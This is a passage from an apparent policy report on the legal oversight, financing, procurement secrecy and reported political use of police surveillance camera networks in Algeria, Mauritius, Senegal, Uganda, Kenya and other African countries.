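In April 2024, before the law required an impact study, the interior minister approved 5,592 new cameras for Algiers, in addition to the 1,837 already running, according to AlgeriaTech. The study must be done before processing begins, so the requirement should cover any high-risk system that the police switched on after the amendments took effect. Officials said the existing cameras had improved traffic flow and sped up responses to incidents. Traffic management is mostly not crime prevention, so the police would need to follow the law's ordinary rules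 for it, including declaring the processing to the authority.

Algeria also has a decree specifically on public cameras. Presidential Decree 15-228 of August 2015 sets general rules for organising and running the national video surveillance system. The data protection law came almost three years later and should normally prevail where the two conflict.

The authority has so far set clearer limits for employers than for the police. Its March 2026 decision on workplace cameras lets employers keep recordings for at most a year and bars public bodies from connecting their cameras to the internet, according to AlgeriaTech. Some installations also need permission from the provincial governor, but defence and interior ministry services are exempt. The other decisions that Gide lists, up to May 2026, concern data protection officers, drug tests for job applicants and biometric attendance systems,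 not police cameras.

The authority can inspect any premises except homes, nobody can invoke professional secrecy to withhold information from it, and obstructing it can lead to two years in prison. Its membership is a weakness, however, because seven of its 16 members represent ministries, including defence and interior, and the President selects three more. Judges, parliament and the national human rights council supply the other six.

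The President formally appoints all the members for renewable five-year terms. The current members took office in 2022, according to CMS, so their terms end in 2027. A member who challenged the police now would soon depend on the President for reappointment.

The public also has less access to the authority's records in Algeria than in Zambia, where anyone can pay to inspect the register of data controllers. Algeria's national register lists files that public authorities are responsible for, but consulting it without being entitled to is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. A journalist therefore cannot simply look up whether the police have declared their cameras.

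### The Prime Minister's certificate in Mauritius

Mauritius's Data Protection Act 2017 follows European rules closely. It requires an impact assessment before large-scale monitoring of public places, and its Data Protection Office is independent by statute. Exceptions must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, a condition close to the three-part test.

The Act also lets the Prime Minister bypass that condition. Personal data are exempt from any provision of the Act if, in the Prime Minister's opinion, the exemption is required to safeguard national security, defence or public security. If someone challenges the exemption in court, a certificate signed by the Prime Minister is conclusive evidence that it was required.

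The Prime Minister's certificate in Mauritius is a much stronger power than Kenya's, which the technology minister issues and a judge could probably still question. The Mauritian Prime Minister has usually also held the home affairs portfolio, and could therefore exempt a police system that he or she is politically responsible for. No certificate for the country's Safe City cameras is publicly known, and without one the police would have to show that any exception was necessary and proportionate.

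Under another clause, which may matter more from day to day, the Act does not apply when ministries, government departments and public agencies exchange information on a need-to-know basis. The police could use this clause to obtain identity card photographs without a certificate. The Act would apply again only once they began comparing the photographs with faces on camera.

Kasenally (2022), in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius*, argued that Mauritius's democratic decline gave people more reason to worry about how the state would use Safe City data. Events two years later supported this concern, at least about security claims. Shortly before the November 2024 election, the authorities restricted social media during a scandal over leaked wiretaps, citing national security and public safety. They lifted the restriction within days after public and political pressure, according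 to the policy observatory Digital Watch. The pressure worked because everyone could see the restriction, but the public might never hear of a certificate covering the cameras.

Mauritian law regulates facial recognition only in part. The 2017 Act treats biometric data as a special category that needs extra justification, but no statute sets specific limits on facial recognition in the street, and the code of practice for police cameras has less force than an Act. In this sense, smart city systems with facial recognition operate without a comprehensive legal framework, as an article in the Mauritian newspaper L'Express states.

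A dispute over fingerprints shows how the courts might approach the cameras. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a citizen's challenge to a new biometric identity card. It found that the state could take people's fingerprints for the card but was not justified in storing them in a central database. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee found that even storing them on the card violated the right to privacy of the citizen, Maharajah Madhewoo, because the government had not shown that the data would be safe.

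The same reasoning could help someone challenge a police archive of face templates, since a court might accept the cameras and still reject the archive. The Prime Minister's certificate would not prevent such a case, because it settles only whether the Data Protection Act applies, and an ordinary Act cannot override the constitution.

An EU assessment may also lead Mauritius to reconsider the certificate. The data protection commissioner, Drudeisha Madhub, said Mauritius would seek an EU adequacy assessment in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *There's no digital ID without data protection*. If successful, it would let companies send personal data from the EU to Mauritius without extra safeguards. EU law requires the assessors to examine national security laws and the authorities' access to data, so they would have good reason to ask about a certificate that no court can question.

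### Senegal requires an opinion before a state system starts

Senegal's Law 2008-12 is the oldest of the six laws, but it has one of the best safeguards for new camera networks. It expressly covers processing for state security, defence, public security and the investigation of crime, subject to special rules. Unless a statute authorises such processing, the government must issue a regulatory act, and it can do so only after the data protection commission has given a reasoned opinion. Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia require impact assessments in some circumstances, but the operator writes them, whereas in Senegal an outside body must give its own view of the system.

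The law also requires the commission's authorisation to process biometric data and to link certain files. A police network with facial recognition falls under both this procedure and the security procedure, so, as under the Malabo Convention, it is unclear whether the commission can block the network or only advise on it. The government would probably argue that an opinion is enough, because the security procedure deals specifically with the state.

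The commission expects operators of other cameras to declare their systems or obtain authorisation before using them. Most of its published decisions on cameras concern businesses and other organisations that monitor their own premises. It is not publicly known whether the commission gave an opinion on the state's smart city network.

CMS reports that none of the 11 countries carried out a prior risk assessment. In Senegal, this was probably not a breach, because the 2008 law does not contain a modern duty to write one. Using the cameras without either a statute or a regulatory act preceded by the commission's opinion would have been a breach.

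The commission is also less dependent on the government than most of its counterparts. The President chooses three of its 11 members, and most of the others come from parliament, the senior courts, the bar, employers and human rights organisations. Someone who wants to know what information the security services hold about them can apply through the commission, which appoints one of its members to investigate. As in Algeria, the person may not learn what that member found.

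The law is old, and its drafters were thinking of files and databases. It has no specific rules on live facial recognition, watchlists or error rates. Officials have worked on a replacement for several years. The replacement could add these rules, but it would weaken the protection against surveillance if it dropped the requirement for a prior opinion.

### Regulators inside the government in Uganda, Rwanda and Zimbabwe

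Uganda, Rwanda and Zimbabwe have data protection laws that cover at least some police work. The bodies responsible for enforcing those laws are within the government or closely tied to it.

#### Uganda

Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019 exempts the security services from only part of the law. It lets them collect data without consent for national security or to fight crime, and relaxes the limits on reusing and storing data for the same purposes. The police must still process data fairly and lawfully, collect only what is relevant and keep it secure. The 2021 regulations require data controllers to register and to assess high-risk processing before it begins.

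As in Zambia, Uganda's cameras arrived before anyone was ready to enforce the law. The government began installing them in 2018, but the Personal Data Protection Office started work only in 2021. Flinders University's *The Peril of Smart Cities for Queer Rights in Africa* puts the number in Kampala alone at more than 5,000, while the IDS researchers counted 5,000 in all of Uganda. The government has since begun introducing digital number plates that let it track vehicles. That project began operating after the 2021 regulations, so the government would find it harder to argue that the duty to assess high-risk processing came too late to apply to it.

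Uganda's Anti-Terrorism Act 2002 allows security officers designated by a minister to carry out electronic surveillance of people suspected of terrorism. This is a clearer legal basis for surveillance than a general duty to prevent crime. It could justify following a particular suspect on camera, but it does not justify recording everyone in Kampala.

The Personal Data Protection Office is part of the National Information Technology Authority, a government agency that helps other public bodies build their computer systems. The Office reports directly to the agency's board, which makes it somewhat independent of the agency's staff but not of the government. In July 2025 it found that Google had broken the law by failing to register and by sending Ugandans' data abroad without showing that the data was protected. It has made no comparable decision about police cameras, even though Wakabi told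 CIVICUS that the authorities use facial recognition to identify and monitor protesters.

#### Rwanda

Rwanda's Law 058/2021 treats biometric data as sensitive and requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. Controllers had until October 2023 to comply. The law appears to contain no general exemption for national security or the police, which helps anyone challenging the cameras. However, public bodies can process data for official tasks without consent.

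The regulator is the National Cyber Security Authority, which parliament created in 2017 under the supervision of the President's office. It is also responsible for protecting the state against cyber threats, so it has expertise that a small data protection office might lack, such as how to test whether outsiders could break into a command centre. But its security mission makes it poorly placed to decide that a security system collects too much data.

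Rwandan police already use roadside cameras to fine drivers for speeding. Rwanda's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A driver could try to use this right to demand that an officer check a fine. That would be a simple way to test whether the law applies to police cameras, and less sensitive than a complaint about facial recognition. No ruling on this question is widely known.

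#### Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's Cyber and Data Protection Act 2021 made the telecoms regulator, POTRAZ, the data protection authority. This saved the cost of a new institution and used technical staff the state already employed. But the body responsible for checking the police therefore answers to a board the President appoints. POTRAZ mainly licenses telephone and internet companies, so it has little experience supervising security agencies.

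The same Act set up a centre in the President's office to handle cyber security and monitor intercepted communications. Parliament strengthened both surveillance and data protection in one law, and gave neither task to a body clearly separate from the executive.

The Act generally requires written consent for processing biometric data, but makes exceptions, including for processing necessary to comply with national security laws. The police would have to identify such a law, or rely on another exception, before using facial recognition. The national security exception is therefore narrower than Egypt's exclusion.

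In 2018 the government agreed to work with the Chinese company CloudWalk on a national facial recognition programme. News reports at the time said that images of Zimbabweans' faces would help the company make its software more accurate on darker skin. The agreement came more than three years before the Act, which now restricts transfers of personal data abroad. It is unclear how many images, if any, the company received. POTRAZ could ask the government what happened to any images it shared and whether CloudWalk still has copies, but no such inquiry has been widely reported.

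Regulations issued in Zimbabwe in September 2024 introduced licences for data controllers and required them to appoint data protection officers. These rules help POTRAZ find out who processes data, but do not limit watchlists or the storage of recordings. Government critics fear that the police use facial recognition to target them, according to CMS.

### Mozambique has constitutional limits but no general law

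Article 71 of Mozambique's constitution forbids public bodies to transfer personal data from one institution's computer files to another's unless a statute or court decision allows it. On a plain reading, the police could not connect their cameras to the identity register without such a statute or decision. None of the other countries' data protection laws states this rule as directly. Article 71 also gives people a right to see and correct data collected about them.

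The same article requires parliament to regulate the protection of personal data, but Mozambique had not passed a general data protection law as of 2025. The Electronic Transactions Law of 2017 imposes some duties on those who process data electronically. INTIC, the government's information technology institute, supervises that law and has been preparing a general bill. Until parliament passes a general law, people recorded in the street have constitutional rights, but no specialised authority can investigate the police.

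Mozambique has also joined the Malabo Convention, which requires each party to create a legal framework for data protection and an independent authority to enforce it. Members of the government may not sit on that authority. Mozambique has neither a general data protection law nor an authority, so it is not meeting these obligations. This is a clearer failure than in Algeria or Uganda, which have not joined the treaty but have laws that do much of what it requires.

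Because Mozambique has no data protection law, its police have installed cameras without having to claim a security exemption. In the other ten countries, a government that wants to avoid the rules must at least claim that an exception applies. A new law would improve matters only if it covered the police. If INTIC's bill copied Egypt's exclusion, people in Maputo would gain rights against banks and shops but not against the operators of the street cameras.

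### Which countries come closest to an adequate framework

Biometric Update described a general lack of dedicated camera laws. Algeria's 2015 decree is an exception, but a decree on how to run a camera network does not necessarily protect the people the cameras record. Wakabi told CIVICUS that all 11 legal frameworks fall short, but whether that is right depends on the standard used.

A 2021 review edited by Roberts sets a demanding standard of nine principles for surveillance law, including approval by a competent judge, reasonable grounds for suspicion, proportionality, later notice to the person concerned and independent oversight. The principles were designed mainly for surveillance of a particular suspect's communications. A camera that records everyone fails the test of reasonable grounds in London as well as in Kampala, so applying the principles strictly would not show which country's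 law is better.

The principles are more useful when applied to how the police use the recordings. A judge could approve adding a name to a watchlist or searching for one person's movements over a month. None of the 11 countries' data protection laws requires such approval for police cameras. Senegal's commission and Algeria's authority can examine a system before it starts, but neither approves individual searches.

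The 11 countries have different strengths.

| Measure | Country that comes closest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control of police searches | Algeria, through automatic logs | National security data are outside the law |
| Outside review before a state system starts | Senegal, through the commission's opinion | No opinion on the camera network is publicly known |
| An impact assessment even for security work | Zambia | The police need not send it to the regulator beforehand |
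| A regulator with members from outside the government | Senegal | The government can probably overrule its opinion |
| Limits on linking police and identity records | Mozambique, through its constitution | No data protection authority to enforce them |
| Enforcement against a state project | Kenya, through the Huduma Namba ruling | The case did not involve the police or the security exemption |

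Algeria has the most complete written rules for police data, though this describes the statute, not how freely Algerians can protest or complain. Senegal has a better process for questioning a project before the government commits to it. Kenya has the strongest enforcement record. Mauritius would rank near the top on several measures if its Prime Minister could not lift the law's protections by certificate.

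Wakabi's conclusion is therefore right if an adequate framework has to work in practice as well as on paper. No regulator or court in the 11 countries is known to have examined a police camera network and decided whether it was necessary and proportionate. The conclusion would be too strong if it meant that regulators can do nothing under the existing laws. Algeria's authority could ask for the Boumerdès impact study now, and Senegal's commission could publish its opinion on the state's cameras or confirm that nobody ever asked for one.

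## Loans, contracts and procurement secrecy

A ministry and its supplier may settle the design of a camera project before the data protection authority hears of it, and the financing may depend on buying from that supplier. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) cites the IDS researchers' example of a typical package, a $250 million soft loan from China Eximbank tied to the purchase of Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Tied loans require the borrower to buy from the lender's country. China Eximbank and China Development Bank, which financed the Nigerian and Zambian networks, belong to the Chinese state, although ADF describes the lenders as private banks.

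### How a government buys a system

In Mauritius, there had been some discussion of upgrading the police's old cameras when Huawei submitted the first detailed proposal, an unsolicited bid, in 2015. The upgrade quickly grew into a national Safe City project, which the government first mentioned publicly in its 2016–17 budget, according to a researcher's account in L'Express. Normally a buyer describes what it needs and suppliers compete to provide it. The police could still have asked whether they needed 4,000 cameras and invited other offers, but they already had a complete proposal and faced little public scrutiny.

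On 19 December 2017 the police signed two 20-year leases with Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, for the cameras, command centre and radios. Mauritius Telecom had its own contract with Huawei, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. The country's current data protection law, which requires impact assessments, took effect the following month. The Data Protection Office could therefore have relied on that requirement only after the signing, though still before the command centre opened in August 2019.

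Mauritius Telecom borrowed $73.7 million from China Eximbank in April 2018, about four months after the contract was signed, and Nigeria's loan followed its ZTE contract by a similar interval. A finance ministry or parliament that reviews such a loan is therefore looking at a project that already has a supplier, but it can still set conditions. The Mauritian government, which guaranteed Mauritius Telecom's loan, could have first required the police to publish an impact assessment. But finance ministries mainly ask whether the state can afford the repayments, and these loans looked affordable. Chen (2018) found that Chinese development loans generally carry interest rates close to market rates, but Mauritius Telecom paid 2 per cent and Nigeria 2.5 per cent, both with a seven-year grace period.

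The lender could also demand an assessment, though its main interests are repayment and exports. The blog mangtariwantok (2012) reproduced a list of lending conditions, apparently China Eximbank's, covering creditworthiness, guarantees and the Chinese share of the contract. For exported products, that share had to be at least half the contract's value. Loans can also remain opaque after formal approval. Côte d'Ivoire's government ratified a 2016 loan for a Huawei video surveillance platform, but AidData could not establish its borrowing terms.

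During installation, the police can check what they have received and the regulator can inspect the system before it goes live. In Mauritius, the work ran late, and by January 2021 the contractor had fitted smart cameras at only 756 of 2,000 planned sites. Some cameras' serial numbers did not match the technical specifications. A delay like this leaves time for an impact assessment but also puts officials under pressure to finish.

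Training usually comes with the equipment and can include the people who are supposed to oversee the police. In 2018 a delegation of South African parliamentarians toured Shanghai's public security bureaus to learn about digital policing, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*. Botswana signed a law enforcement cooperation agreement with China after buying Huawei's system. Parliaments could ask for the course materials, which would show how the supplier expects the police to use the cameras.

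Maintenance is the longest stage of a surveillance project. Wakabi told CIVICUS that Chinese loans make systems affordable in the short term but leave governments dependent on outside companies for repairs, system management and upgrades. Systems can also fall idle, as Nigeria's network did when the government did not pay to run it. The regulator has another chance to ask for an assessment at each maintenance renewal or software upgrade, but officials often treat renewals and upgrades as technical matters, even when an upgrade adds facial recognition.

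### Security purchases in Kenyan and Nigerian law

Kenya's procurement statute, available as Kenya Law's *Public Procurement and Asset Disposal Act*, makes open tendering the preferred method. A camera project could avoid it in at least four ways:

- Section 4(2)(f) excludes purchases under agreements between Kenya and a foreign government, agency or "entity", unless regulations provide otherwise. The government could argue that a state-owned Chinese bank is such an entity.
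- Section 4(2)(e) excludes public-private partnerships, which have their own statute. Murkomen has mentioned partnerships with private companies as a way to pay for the six-city system.
- Section 90 allows classified purchases from a list that the Cabinet approves. Those involved must not disclose information that could compromise national security.
- Section 103(2)(d) allows a direct purchase from an existing supplier when new equipment must be compatible with the old.

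The last route would be hard to use for the six-city project because the buyer must consider the "limited size" of the new purchase compared with the original one. A system costing up to KSh25 billion would be far larger than the KSh14.9 billion Safaricom network. The Legal 500, a guide for lawyers, describes the classified route as a procedure for national security organs, which under the constitution do not include the interior ministry. Passing off an ordinary purchase as classified to avoid open tendering is an offence. The procurement regulator monitors classified purchases but makes its recommendations to a minister, so the public may never learn of a violation.

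Kenya's Access to Information Act 2016 requires public bodies to publish the price, supplier, scope and completion period of each contract they sign. But the Act has a national security exemption, which covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of security systems. This gives the police a good reason to withhold a map of blind spots or firewall settings, but a much weaker reason to withhold the price or the supplier's name. A court can order disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm.

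Nigeria's federal procurement law excludes "special goods, works and services" for national defence or security, according to FAOLEX's *Public Procurement Act no. 14 of 2007* (2007), a summary in a UN legal database. As worded, section 15(2) applies the law to such a purchase only if the President expressly approves. Police cameras could easily count as security goods, and competition for those contracts would then depend on the President's decision. The Act covers only federal purchases, so Lagos State's cameras come under the state's own rules.

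Nigeria's Freedom of Information Act 2011 is more favourable to people asking about cameras. Officials may withhold information that could harm defence or international affairs, unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. Under section 28, a security classification does not by itself prevent disclosure. Campaigners won the 2023 court order to disclose details of payments to the ZTE project's contractors.

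Lenders also impose secrecy. *How China Lends* examined 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned entities and governments in 24 developing countries, and found clauses that barred borrowers from revealing the terms or even the existence of a debt. Every contract in the sample signed after 2014 contained or referred to a broad confidentiality clause, according to ThePrint. Only two of 142 contracts with other lenders had a potentially comparable clause. Most of the Chinese clauses allowed disclosure "required by law", so an African parliament could overcome many of them by passing a law that requires the government to publish its loan agreements.

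Nigeria's debt office has published the amount, dates and repayments of the ZTE loan, as TheCable's *The 11 projects funded by China’s $3.1bn loan to Nigeria* reports. These figures help people check the debt, but they don't cover the cameras' software or who can see the recordings.

### What the Mauritian auditor found

Mauritius's constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all records relating to the public accounts. But when the National Audit Office asked for the Safe City leases, the police refused to provide them in full, citing non-disclosure clauses. Lex's April 2021 legal column, *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers*, quotes the clause from the second lease, which prohibited disclosure of proprietary information to any third party without the other side's written permission. Even if the police believed the clause bound them, they could have asked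 Mauritius Telecom for permission.

The auditors considered the clauses constitutionally questionable. The Prime Minister told parliament that the auditors should have sought the Attorney General's opinion. Lex replied that the statute provides for such opinions on the meaning of an "enactment", that a lease is not an enactment, and that the constitution should prevail over a contract in any case. The constitutional argument is the stronger one, because otherwise any ministry could avoid an audit by signing a confidentiality agreement.

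The auditors saw only extracts but published the main sums, which L'Express reported in *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021). The cameras and command centre would cost $410 million over 20 years and the radios $46 million. The total of $456 million matches the IDS researchers' figure for Mauritius's spending. Most of that money is not yet due, since eight years of payments on the published schedule would come to about $170 million.

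The leases cost about six times as much as the Chinese loan. The loan covered only part of the Huawei contract, and the leases may include two decades of maintenance, so the gap does not prove that the police overpaid. But the government awarded the contract directly, and the auditors received no evidence that anyone had checked whether the lease payments were fair.

Parliamentary inquiries have overcome secrecy in other ways. Nigeria's House of Representatives questioned ZTE's representative in public and learned from the central bank that a loan payment was due. The Nigerian lawmakers and the Mauritian auditors both concentrated on money, and neither group is known to have asked for an impact assessment. A legislature could request one at its next hearing with little extra effort.

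### Who can reach the recordings

An engineer who repairs a command centre often needs an administrator's account, which may open the same databases that police officers search. Whether working on site or connecting from abroad, the engineer might see recordings, copy a faulty database for testing or take away error logs that contain images. DFRLab also warns of a real risk of backdoors, which are hidden means of access that a manufacturer builds into hardware or software. But a government that worries only about backdoors may overlook the access it has agreed to give engineers.

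Outsiders can also break into surveillance systems. In 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had copied footage from security cameras at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. The incident suggests that foreign intelligence services may find such recordings worth stealing, but it is not evidence that suppliers misuse their maintenance accounts.

The government of Mauritius said that the police had custody of the recordings, police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom held them, and the company said they were at the Government Online Centre, a public body under the technology ministry. Someone who wanted to see or correct a recording could not have been sure whom to ask. AidData found that the agreement on hosting the servers was still unfinished in January 2021, well after the command centre opened.

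A contract could settle most of these questions.

| Subject | What the contract would need to require |
|---|---|
| Storage | The police keep recordings, face templates and backups at named sites in the country |
| Remote repairs | A police employee opens, watches and closes each session |
| Access records | The system logs every search and copy, and the supplier cannot alter the log |
| Testing and training | The supplier uses artificial images, or pictures of volunteers |
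| Transfer abroad | The supplier sends nothing out of the country without written approval for a specific purpose |
| Subcontractors | The supplier names them and binds them to the same rules |
| End of the contract | The supplier hands over passwords and usable copies of the data, then deletes its own |
| Oversight | The auditor, regulator and parliament may read the contract and the logs |

Local storage alone would not be enough to protect the recordings, because an engineer abroad can view recordings on a server in Lusaka. A contract cannot fully protect data from a foreign state either. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US cloud providers store abroad. The recordings are safer if the supplier has no standing access and they are encrypted with keys that only the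 police hold.

### Chinese suppliers and their competitors

Wakabi told CIVICUS that Chinese companies are the main suppliers and financiers of surveillance technology in the countries studied. Companies from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sell it there, but the Chinese companies have the advantage of offering a complete package, which can include their own financing. CSIS names Huawei's Smart City Solutions programme as one way for African states to fund surveillance projects. But a government that buys a package without competing bids cannot tell whether the price is fair.

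Other exporters also offer finance. South Korea's export-import bank agreed to fund cameras in Lusaka, and such banks exist largely to help their own country's companies sell abroad. Concerns about foreign access to data also extend beyond China. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, describes a US–Kenya health agreement that combines up to $1.6 billion in American support with US access to Kenyan health information systems. The agreement does not involve cameras, but it raises the same question of what a government gives up in return for money.

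*Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, an earlier IDS review, found little direct evidence that Chinese surveillance products have more authoritarian potential than others. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, similarly distinguished documented abuses of Chinese-supplied systems from fears based on assumptions. The lack of comparative evidence does not show that all suppliers are equally safe. But searching a face archive intrudes on privacy equally, whoever made the software, and American involvement has not made the system in Egypt's new capital transparent.

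Buying from several countries can make responsibility harder to trace. The newsletter CybAfrique reports that Mauritius's previous government connected interception tools from Verint, a company with Israeli roots, to Mauritius Telecom's network. The newsletter is a weak source for such a serious allegation. If the report is right, Mauritius Telecom, which leases Chinese cameras to the police, also hosted another country's technology for listening to calls.

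### Supplier promotion and government choice

One explanation for the spread of these systems is that China promotes them. In 2015 it launched the Digital Silk Road, its programme of technology projects abroad. Jili counted 16 African governments that used Huawei's surveillance technology by October 2025. *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (Shinn, 2026) cites a wider count of at least 26 countries with Chinese safe city systems, including planned and stalled ones. Mauritius is good evidence for this explanation, because a modest police upgrade there grew after Huawei's bid.

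Jili's study for DFRLab gives more weight to demand. African leaders buy Chinese systems because they are available and affordable and seem to address poor infrastructure and local security threats. Jili also cautions against idealising this choice, since a government with little money and few lenders has limited options. Guinea's new loan illustrates the appeal. It will pay for equipment at 324 sites in eight cities. The equipment is supposed to help with policing, emergencies, urban planning and governance, so several ministries have a reason to want it.

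Both explanations can apply to one project. Data Center Dynamics reported that Kenya was already building Konza, a technology city outside Nairobi, and was well behind schedule when Huawei agreed to build a data centre and smart city systems there with a concessional Chinese loan. Kenya planned the city, but the loan helped determine who would equip it. Zambian officials' later reluctance to expand smart city surveillance suggests that African governments can also resist a supplier when they think a project will hurt them politically or financially.

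Cheap Chinese credit probably affects the size and supplier of a surveillance system more than whether a government wants one. Some governments have pursued systems without first securing a Chinese loan. Kenya's interior minister announced the six-city system before its financing was decided, which would be unusual if lenders were the main cause of such projects. Nigeria's defence ministry turned to a British company for its planned security network.

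## Reported use against protesters and critics, and the remedies open to them

Critics of the camera networks argue that governments bought them to fight crime and then used them against their opponents. The evidence is strongest for Uganda, where the police confirmed that cameras had helped them trace protesters. It is much weaker for the other four countries that critics most often name.

The table grades only the evidence on the use of cameras against protesters and critics. Use is "documented" if officials confirmed it or a record proves it. A "credible allegation" is supported by some specific but unconfirmed evidence. "Fear" means people believe the police use cameras this way, but no published case shows it.

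| Country | Report | Likely means of identification | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Police traced suspects after protests in November 2020 | Cameras, covert agents, statements by people already in custody | Documented for cameras, credible allegation for facial recognition |
| Kenya | The state monitored activists in 2024 and 2025, and several were later abducted | Phone data more likely than cameras | Credible allegation of surveillance, with no proven role for cameras |
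| Mozambique | Cameras stand in opposition areas | No identified person named | Credible allegation about location only |
| Zimbabwe | Police target critics with facial recognition | Unknown | Fear |
| Algeria | Police arrested protesters | Unknown | Fear |

### Uganda

Ugandan opposition politicians predicted that the police cameras would be used against critics. In 2019 Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change, then the largest opposition party, called the CCTV project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). The police spokesperson, Fred Enanga, denied that the force used Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, as Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology* reports.

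On 18 and 19 November 2020, the arrest of two presidential candidates in Uganda set off protests in which more than 50 people died. Police then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested, according to *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa report copied in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* retold that report as if cameras had traced all 836, but the number they actually traced is not publicly known.

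The police statement also does not establish that software recognised anyone. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) described officers "scrutinizing the videos" for people who had burned tyres, looted shops or undressed women wearing yellow, the ruling party's colour. It also mentioned covert agents and said detained protesters were helping to identify others. Police may properly use footage to investigate arson and assault. The arrests would be much harder to defend if the 836 suspects included peaceful marchers, but these reports do not list them by offence.

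The best evidence on facial recognition comes from Bloomberg's *Uganda's sweeping surveillance state is built on national ID cards*, a 2024 investigation with the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. At a science fair in Kampala where police were demonstrating the Huawei system, two officers told the reporter that they could enter someone's photograph from the national identity register and receive an alert when a camera captured that face. Bloomberg also reported that the cameras were concentrated along roads near the homes of key opposition figures. This is good evidence of what the police can do, but the investigation does not name an opponent whom officers followed in this way.

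Rosemary Kisembo, who heads the identity authority, denied that police could easily search the register, saying they always needed a court order and the system recorded every search. But a third officer described searches run for friends without any order. The Auditor General's 2022 findings fit the officer's account better, showing that 67 companies and state bodies had "irregular" and "ad hoc" access to the register and that 41 of them had signed no agreement on how they could use the data. An independent auditor could use the log Kisembo described to check whether officers had looked up opposition politicians.

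Other Ugandan cases involve phone records and online accounts, and not necessarily cameras. Investigators tracked the movements, phone records and social media accounts of Agather Atuhaire, a journalist who had exposed parliament's spending on luxury cars, according to a leaked official report that Bloomberg saw. They could have followed Atuhaire's movements by phone, by camera or in person. Frank Kisakye, in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, reports a claim by the campaign group Unwanted Witness that Huawei helped hack the opposition leader Bobi Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts, which led to mass arrests around the 2021 election. Huawei has denied any involvement in hacking.

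Human Rights Watch's *Uganda military seizing government critics* (2026) found that security forces had unlawfully seized at least five critics since mid-June 2026. Several had recently criticised the government online or in interviews, and most were well known, so soldiers would not have needed facial recognition to identify them.

### Kenya

According to CMS, the IDS researchers found that the authorities used surveillance to monitor Kenyan activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests, and that several of these activists were later abducted. The abductions are well documented. Kenya's national human rights commission counted 82 between June and December 2024. The police denied involvement, and President William Ruto promised in December that the abductions would stop. It is much less clear how the abductors found their victims.

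Phone data is a more likely means of finding protesters and critics than cameras are. A phone that is switched on reveals its approximate location to the network, and call records show whom its owner talks to. Shabibi (2026), in *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime*, argues that states rely on this data to find and target people, and that human rights groups have neglected it because they focus on spyware, which is rare. The paper draws on Shabibi's investigative journalism in Kenya, some of it unpublished. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, has said it gives customers' data to the authorities only when the law requires it.

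Shabibi compares phone networks with spyware, not street cameras, so the argument does not rule out a role for cameras. But if Kenya still had no central system for matching footage with identity records in June 2026, as Murkomen said, the police could not have used the Nairobi network to identify large numbers of protesters automatically. They could still have recognised a few people by eye, or published pictures and asked for names.

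### Mozambique, Zimbabwe and Algeria

The press release that IPS ran states as a research finding that Mozambique's cameras are in places where the opposition is concentrated. Wakabi was more cautious in his CIVICUS interview, saying this had "reportedly" happened. Neither account names anyone the police identified with these cameras.

The location of cameras is also ambiguous evidence of political targeting. Opposition parties often do well in crowded city districts, where police may want cameras because of robbery and traffic. Researchers could compare the camera sites with election results and recorded crime. The case for political targeting would be much stronger if opposition districts had more cameras than government strongholds with similar populations and crime rates. A commentary in Global Voices extended the Mozambican finding to all the countries studied, but the press release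 does not support that extension.

Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities in Zimbabwe, as in Uganda, use facial recognition to identify and monitor critics, even after protests have ended. The press release states only that critics "fear" this. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that Huawei and Hikvision have led the installation of facial recognition cameras in the main cities, which makes the fear reasonable. But no widely reported arrest in Zimbabwe has been traced to a camera match. Neither Zimbabwe's government nor Mozambique's appears to have answered these claims in detail.

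Algerian police have detained many peaceful protesters, including about 500 on 19 June 2020, according to the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies report *Algeria change within continuity the 2020 constitutional revision*. Saada reports that the police present their new cameras as a tool for preventing crime and coordinating operations. Jouini, who wrote the IDS report's chapter on Algeria, says it is not known whether cameras led to protest arrests. Footage would matter more for arrests made at home days later than for arrests at a demonstration, where officers can see the people they detain, so a record of when and where each arrest took place would help settle the question.

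ADF adds an example from the Republic of the Congo, which is not among the 11 countries. Researchers noted several arrests of opposition figures, journalists and activists there while cameras were spreading through Brazzaville and Pointe-Noire. The timing does not show that the cameras led to the arrests.

### The chilling effect

Cameras can discourage protest even if they never lead to an arrest. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or demonstrations because they fear the consequences of being watched. This effect matters for the three-part test because a court must weigh the benefits of surveillance against all the harm it causes, including harm to people the police never approach.

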